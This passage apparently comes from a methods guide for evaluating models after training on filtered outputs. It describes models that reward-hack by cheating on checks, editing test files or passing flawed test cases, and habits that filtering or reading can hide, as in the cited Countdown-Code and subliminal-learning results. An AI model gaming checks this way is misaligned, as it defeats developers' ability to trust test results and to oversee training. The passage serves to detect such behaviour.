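**Unfiltered samples.** Because the filtered data contain only what the filter accepted, a reviewer also needs a random sample of what the reinforced model wrote before filtering, including wrong answers, and a sample of what the new model writes. Comparing them shows whether a habit became rarer or only less visible. The samples need to be large. If 1.2% of traces contain cheating, as in *Countdown-Code*, a random sample of 100 has a 30% chance of including none of them. Sometimes no amount of reading will reveal the habit, as with the number sequences in the subliminal-learning experiments. Those experiments suggest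 a control for such cases, in which the developer fine-tunes a second copy of the starting checkpoint on traces from a model without the suspected habit, then compares how the two copies behave.

The reviewer gives the model tasks where it can pass the check without doing the work, such as a coding problem with a wrong test case or a test file the model can edit. A private check then measures how often the model really succeeds. The tests should include the prompt format from training, since Nief and colleagues found that a trait could nearly vanish under a different system prompt.

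A model that shows no cheating right after the round may still start cheating during later reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating was almost absent after fine-tuning and rose sharply only during reinforcement learning. To check for this, the reviewer can run a short reinforcement learning stage, on tasks with a known loophole, on copies of both the new model and the checkpoint from before the round. If the new model starts cheating sooner, the round has probably passed on a tendency that ordinary tests would miss.
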